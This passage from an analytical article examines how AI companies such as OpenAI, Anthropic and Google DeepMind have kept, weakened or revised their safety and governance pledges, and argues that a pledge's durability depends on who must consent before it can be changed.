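| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Safety measures fall behind | Anthropic itself | Weakened in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind: ethics board for AGI | AGI | Those who signed the agreement | Unpublished, and independence talks failed |
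| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | None | Nobody outside the company | Narrower pilot began in November |
| Six companies: White House Accord | None | Nobody in court | OpenAI counts its pilot towards it |

The pledges that would have triggered a specific change when a project succeeded have lasted least well. OpenAI's profit cap and Microsoft's AGI clause are gone, and nobody outside Google can confirm that DeepMind's ethics board would take charge. The broad promises in OpenAI's Charter remain, but so far OpenAI has given up little because of them.

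### Broken when costly, or openly revised?

The timing suggests that companies drop or weaken pledges when keeping them would hurt their business. OpenAI removed its profit cap after investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the change. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause at a time when pausing could have let its rivals get ahead.

The companies can answer that they revised their pledges openly because circumstances had changed. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons, and two attorneys general examined OpenAI's restructuring for months. OpenAI warned in its Charter that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less research. Altman now treats a willingness to change position as a principle. A company could do harm by keeping every promise it made in 2018 regardless of what it had since learned about AI.

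If companies revised their pledges only in response to new evidence, some revisions should add to their obligations. The evaluator programme is one example, since it gives outsiders access they didn't have before. But it came when politicians and the public were angry about the Hugging Face attack, so refusing might have hurt OpenAI more than agreeing. The same decision can reflect both new evidence and self-interest, because a change in circumstances often makes a promise harder to keep.

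Whether a pledge lasts may depend on who has to agree before the company can change it. OpenAI's non-profit kept control of the business because two attorneys general could object on the public's behalf. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to change the AGI clause, but Microsoft had the most to lose from that clause. A promise to share the gains from AGI would be more durable if the company needed the consent of the intended recipients, or of a government acting for them, to change it. The recipients would need to obtain that right early, since all of these companies changed their pledges even while they still depended on investors, staff and governments.
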